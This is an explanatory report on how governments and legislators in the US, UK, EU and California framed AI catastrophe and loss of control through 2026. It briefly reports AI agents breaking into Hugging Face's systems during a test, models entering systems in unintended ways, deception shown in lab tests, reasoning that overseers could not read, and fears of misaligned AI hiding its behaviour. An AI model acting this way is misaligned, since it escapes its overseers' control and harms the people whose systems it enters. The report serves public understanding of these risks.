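The Biden administration announced an American AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate. The institute's mission was to advance the science of AI safety, including work on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Much of its work came from Biden's executive order of October 2023, which listed the ability to evade human control through deception as one sign of a dangerous model. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

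On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department said the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre would also assess rival countries' AI, look for back doors in it, and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

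The new mission mentions neither individual rights nor AI that evades control. The word "demonstrable" does not necessarily exclude AI that evades control, because researchers had already demonstrated deceptive behaviour in laboratory tests. In January 2026 the centre returned to the subject when it asked for advice on securing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its concerns included models that pursue the wrong objectives even when no attacker is involved. The US government therefore also kept part of the idea of catastrophic risk, but treated it as a computer security problem.

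| Subject | UK, Nov 2023 | UK since Feb 2025 | US, 2023–24 | US since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Bias and individual rights | Included | Dropped | Included | Dropped |
| Loss of control | Named as a test area | Absent from the announcement, kept in research | Named in Biden's order | Absent from the mission, present in work on agents |
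| Rival countries' AI | Not singled out | Tests models from anywhere | Not singled out | A central task |

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, building on an agreement at the Seoul summit. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' work but no longer mentions its purpose, safety.

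### Why "security" appeals to officials

Political scientists call it "securitization" when leaders persuade an audience that something threatens the survival of what the audience values and therefore justifies exceptional measures. In this theory, "existential threat" has a looser meaning than human extinction and may refer to a threat to a single state.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organisations and experts, and the press. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, and then interpreted the passages.

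They found two kinds of language in the government texts. Officials who speak of threats name an enemy, stress urgency and justify unusual measures. Officials who speak of risks describe diffuse future harms and propose preventing them through ordinary regulation. Biden's order mostly uses the language of risk, with "regulation" making up 20.32 per cent of its codings and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In a 2019 report from a national security commission, which refers to China 696 times, the figures were 3.34 and 10.67 per cent.

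Lutnick's statement fits the language of threats well because it refers to foreign adversaries. Kyle's fits less well because, although he spoke of people who would use AI against Britain's institutions, the remedy was mostly laboratory research, which is hardly an exceptional measure. Loss of control involves no enemy, which may be why both men left it out of their announcements while the research continued.

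This is an inference, because the newest texts in the study date from 2024, before either renaming, and all of them are American. The sample is also small, with only 25 texts, and its press texts came from just two outlets. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspected that Trump's first administration tended to speak of threats and Biden's of risks, but they considered their evidence inconclusive.

They prefer the language of risk because talk of threats can feed an arms race, but they think a national security frame is sometimes appropriate. For example, a government that requires its AI developers to stop their models from helping with biological weapons makes other countries safer too, even if it only wants to protect its own citizens.

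Even the word "safety" means different things to different governments. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear closest to it in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest was "health" in the EU, "robustness" in the United States, and "stability" in China. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so the distinction Kyle drew is hard to express in Chinese. Word counts can't show what officials intended, but they are a reason to be cautious about how much governments agreed on at Bletchley.

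### An objection from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think the trouble started earlier, when AI companies and AI safety organisations took over the word "safety" from engineers. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts these groups with Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought experts should estimate the harm a technology might do, and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

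AI has no set limit on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that technologists have set their own tolerances, which they justify by citing a race with China and speculative "existential" risks. They say technologists have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without keeping their established meaning. As a result, they argue, armed forces adopt unreliable systems that ordinary safety engineering would reject.

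The paper is right that a limit is missing, because the British institute can report that a model has become better at hacking, but no government has decided how much better is too much. Its argument about motives is less convincing, since many people who warn of extinction want AI development to slow down. Starr's method also depends on knowing how a technology fails, and researchers are only beginning to learn this about systems that resist control. Since the paper is mainly about military AI, it doesn't establish that work on loss of control has displaced ordinary engineering at the institutes.

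### Systemic risk in European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. Such a risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, but it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it.

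The Act's preamble repeats the Bletchley wording on unintended "issues of control". It also mentions self-replicating models, bias and disinformation, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". This range of risks is closer to the full spectrum Harris described than to Sunak's extreme case.

A code of practice published in July 2025 is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the Act, which is mandatory. The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with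 fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Fifty-one deaths in California

California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill that OpenAI, Meta and Google had opposed. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

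The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- committing a cyber-attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Companies don't need the state's permission to release a model.

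The law covers the risk that terrorists will make a nerve agent with a frontier model's expert help and kill 51 people in a railway station, provided the model's help goes beyond what they could have found in other public sources. It would not cover the risk of the same attack if it killed 50 people, seriously injured nobody else and did little damage to property.

The British government's 2023 discussion paper described a gradual route to loss of control. In a hypothetical case of this kind, companies and public bodies hand power grids, hospitals and banks to AI systems over fifteen years, until people can no longer take them back. Along the way, faults kill 20 people at a time in 1,000 unconnected incidents. The definition covers none of these 20,000 deaths, because no single incident kills more than 50 people. It also doesn't cover the loss of control itself, which doesn't happen on any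 particular day. It isn't even clear that a model "evades" control when people have handed that control over.

A separate rule narrows this gap a little by requiring developers to tell the state's emergency office when they lose control of a frontier model and someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Officials might therefore learn of some of the incidents that contribute to a slow catastrophe. The European definition is better suited to gradual harm because it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident or to include a death.

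Human extinction would meet California's definition if it came suddenly, for instance through a plague that a model had helped to design. The law would then put eight billion deaths in the same category as the 51 in the railway station. A gradual but permanent collapse, which is just as existential, could fall outside the definition. The law also lacks the kind of limit that Starr proposed for nuclear power. Legislators specified how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but they described its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", and developers make the first judgement of what that means.

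## How have the US Congress and the White House talked about AI catastrophe?

Senators questioned AI executives about human extinction in May 2023. Lawmakers of both parties returned to the subject in September 2026, after employees of Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. Presidents have been more guarded. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with weapons, hacking and AI that evades control, but did not mention extinction. Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and two weeks later signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. By December 2026 members of Congress had drafted three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, but none had become law.

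### Three sessions in the Senate

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the industry. The subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

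Altman responded by talking about jobs. He said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. That was much milder than the sentence Blumenthal had read, and milder than the extinction statement Altman signed two weeks later.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, intentionally or not, "to kill all of us", and to tell him what rules they would write. Altman proposed independent audits, tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and an agency to license the most capable models.

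The same subcommittee heard testimony from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on 25 July. Amodei warned of a catastrophic risk from misuse: within two or three years, AI might supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack. Bengio and Russell were more concerned with loss of control. Blumenthal had changed his emphasis since May and now spoke of out-of-control, self-replicating AI. In September, he and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for licensing advanced models, which Congress did not enact.

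On 6 December Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell came again. The other guests included Malo Bourgon, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless researchers learn to control it first, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers such fears exaggerated. The following May, Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap in which they recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and asked Senate committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release.

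### What Trump kept from Biden's approach

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order singled out models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber-attacks, or evading human control through deception. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to report their safety test results to the government. This requirement went further than the promises seven companies had made at the White House that July, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records.

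Trump revoked the order in January 2025. MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months* reports that within days he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the order and have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered his own policy. Vance gave his Paris speech in February.

The resulting AI Action Plan appeared on 23 July 2025. According to *White House Issues Executive Orders on AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, the plan prioritized innovation, exports and national security risks over consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and climate. It still covered most of the catastrophic misuses on Biden's list. The plan warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks through cyber-attacks and weapons of mass destruction. It called for government evaluations of frontier models and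 for screening of customers who order synthetic DNA.

Unlike Biden's order, the plan did not present AI that deceives or resists people as a danger to the public. It promised research into how AI systems work and how to control them, but mainly because the armed forces could not rely on systems whose behaviour they could not predict. That research could still help to prevent a loss of control.

Trump signed another order on 2 June 2026. It asked developers to let the government see certain new models up to 30 days before other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The sharing was voluntary, and the White House presented the order mainly as a cyber defence measure.

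### Coxon, Hubinger and a frightened Congress

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Washington was still reacting to this when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reported in the Axios news article *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had given up his shares in the company in order to speak.

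Several people still working at Anthropic agreed with him. One, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Another, Samuel Marks, thought it could happen in the next few years.

Hubinger gave a number, which the extinction statement of 2023 had not. It was his personal judgement and did not come from a model or a survey. Words convey such odds badly. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, a 12 per cent chance is "highly unlikely", but few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. Coxon's claim was about what AI developers believe. The agreement of colleagues supports it, at least for Anthropic, but their views on the danger itself are not independent,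 because they share a workplace and read the same papers.

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Solender's count covers everyone who wanted Congress to act, including some who avoided the word "extinction". Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington "needs to wake up". Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, referred to legislation on "catastrophic risks". Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked the House speaker to convene a special session.

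They proposed very different remedies:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, promoted a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" in AI systems.
- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wanted a select committee on AI.

Moran was cautious, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. They had four working days left before the November elections and planned to spend part of them on a bill about data centres.

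Senator Kennedy, who had spoken in 2023 of a "berserk wing" of the AI community, planned to introduce an AI kill-switch bill on 16 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on that bill, Sanders's proposal or Hawley's safety bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

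Sanders also arranged for Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the July attack, to brief senators of both parties privately on 16 September. The same day, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), described "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". This wording is more careful than most politicians' language because it presents catastrophe as a serious prospect and extinction as a possible one. The signatories wanted binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, and they asked Congress to leave stronger state laws in place.

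### Trump's hoax

On 12 September Amodei, one of the companies' leaders, published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That much damage would be hundreds of times California's threshold for a catastrophe, though it would not be an extinction. Altman, another company leader, agreed that competition did not justify recklessness.

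Trump responded on 14 September in a series of social media posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI "taking over the World" and "destroying Humanity" "a HOAX". He compared the warnings to those about climate change and claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. That afternoon he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

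Trump made one argument about the companies' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". In Paris, Vance had distrusted such requests for the opposite reason, because he thought the rules would protect the largest companies. The administration can hardly use both arguments as a general explanation of why executives ask for rules.

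Although Trump rejected the story of AI destroying humanity, he took credit for restraining an AI company. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. It had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traced the rhetoric to a wider dispute. Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and had suggested with his podcast co-hosts that the September alarm was a coordinated operation before the elections.

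### An accord and a new name for AI

On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, each company is to set up four layers of checks: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

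The accord, which Trump signed two weeks after the hoax posts, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. It also commits the companies to monitor "alignment" and to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Such break-ins are a form of loss of control, because a model could do this without being told to. The companies had recently disclosed several such incidents, and the behaviour had alarmed Congress. The accord does not list extinction, the outcome that Coxon feared.

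The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text as saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Sacks thought the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start". In the same week, his company's draft investor prospectus leaked, with a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

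That day, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the change applies to letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but not to existing statutes and regulations. The order takes its definition from a law on AI research, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set.

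Under that definition, officials who follow the order would call even a spam filter a Super Intelligence. This confuses public debate because "superintelligence" already had a frightening meaning. When Sanders proposes to ban superintelligence, he means AI far beyond human ability. The White House chose the name to convey promise, but it leaves federal agencies without a distinct term for the systems that Coxon, Hinton and Sanders were warning about.

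The new term quickly met resistance. Governor Newsom told California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and Lieu predicted that Congress would use the new term only for models at or near true superintelligence. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that even federal departments mix the two terms. The energy department, for example, announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but six of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

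### The hearing on "rogue AI"

The next day, 30 September, Hawley chaired a Senate homeland security subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Two of the witnesses, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, came from organisations that test AI models. The others were the law professor Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development. Altman had declined an invitation.

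In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo told senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence by trying to automate AI research itself. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance of success by the end of 2028. People would then, he said, resemble the board of a company whose staff were all AI systems, and would depend on those systems to explain what was going on. He feared that misaligned AI might hide its behaviour until it was too late, although he did not use the word "extinction". He asked for far more openness from the companies, and wanted the share of computing power they devote to AI research cut from around half to, for example, 10 per cent.

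Hobbhahn described the recent incidents as "warning shots". When Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could not clearly interpret, he replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language they could not follow. Gaudette gave a less dramatic account, saying that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier more than it was enabling new kinds. In one case, an attacker used AI to try thousands of passwords on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

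Hawley said, "If you break it, you pay for it," and announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Ohm thought existing law on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices already offered some routes to compensation. Criminal law was harder to apply because prosecutors usually have to prove intent and the statutes assume a human culprit. He urged strict liability where AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that a victim would not have to prove the company was careless.

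Strict liability would be a stronger rule than Hawley's, since recklessness is difficult to prove when a company keeps its tests secret. Both rules would suit Hawley's examples of a crippled emergency room or a bank that locks out its customers, but they suit existential risk poorly. A company has no further financial reason to be careful about damage beyond what it could pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. These limits are an argument for rules that apply before harm occurs, which the Democrats on the panel favoured. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments would not be enough.

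Blumenthal argued for another bill, which he was sponsoring with Hawley. It would have the energy department test advanced AI for "adverse AI incidents", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). These include loss of control and foreign adversaries using AI as a weapon, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The definition therefore covers both loss of control and the effects on jobs that had worried Blumenthal in 2023. Harris had also grouped present and future harms together, but she called them all existential, which the bill does not.

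Several senators objected that restraint would help China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". But Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own economy (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

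Gallego's reply is good on the question of control, because the Chinese Communist Party has obvious reasons to fear software that ignores orders. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, since Beijing might police its AI agents strictly and still build more capable models than a slower America would. The objection is incomplete too, because an American lead offers little protection if nobody can control the most advanced systems. The lead matters more for misuse, where it is important who has the technology. Earlier that month, Altman had drawn a different conclusion from the rivalry, saying that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

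### Bills and deadlines in December

By early December the general calls for action had become detailed legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override a stronger state law, which California's might become.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main power |
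|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards, block release and limit the growth of capabilities |

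The proposals address dangers at different points in a model's development and use. Schiff's licensing system focuses on a model's release. The SAFE AI Act also covers models that a company uses only internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It is the only proposal that addresses the process Kokotajlo described. Its regulator could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research.

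Under the draft, the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, a judgement that California initially leaves to developers. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which could be most of the time available on Kokotajlo's forecast. However, the secretary would have emergency powers to halt development almost at once. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none.

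The White House set nearer deadlines for the companies that signed its accord. They have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported. These dates make the promises easier to check, but the accord is still voluntary, so a company that misses them breaks no law.

Trump's language has softened since the hoax posts. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. That position is compatible with outside auditors whom the companies choose and pay, but not with a federal licence to release a model. Democrats, who take control of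 Congress in January, would need either his signature or two-thirds of both houses to create such a licence. On 4 December Trump again defended his new name for AI, but said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful" with it.
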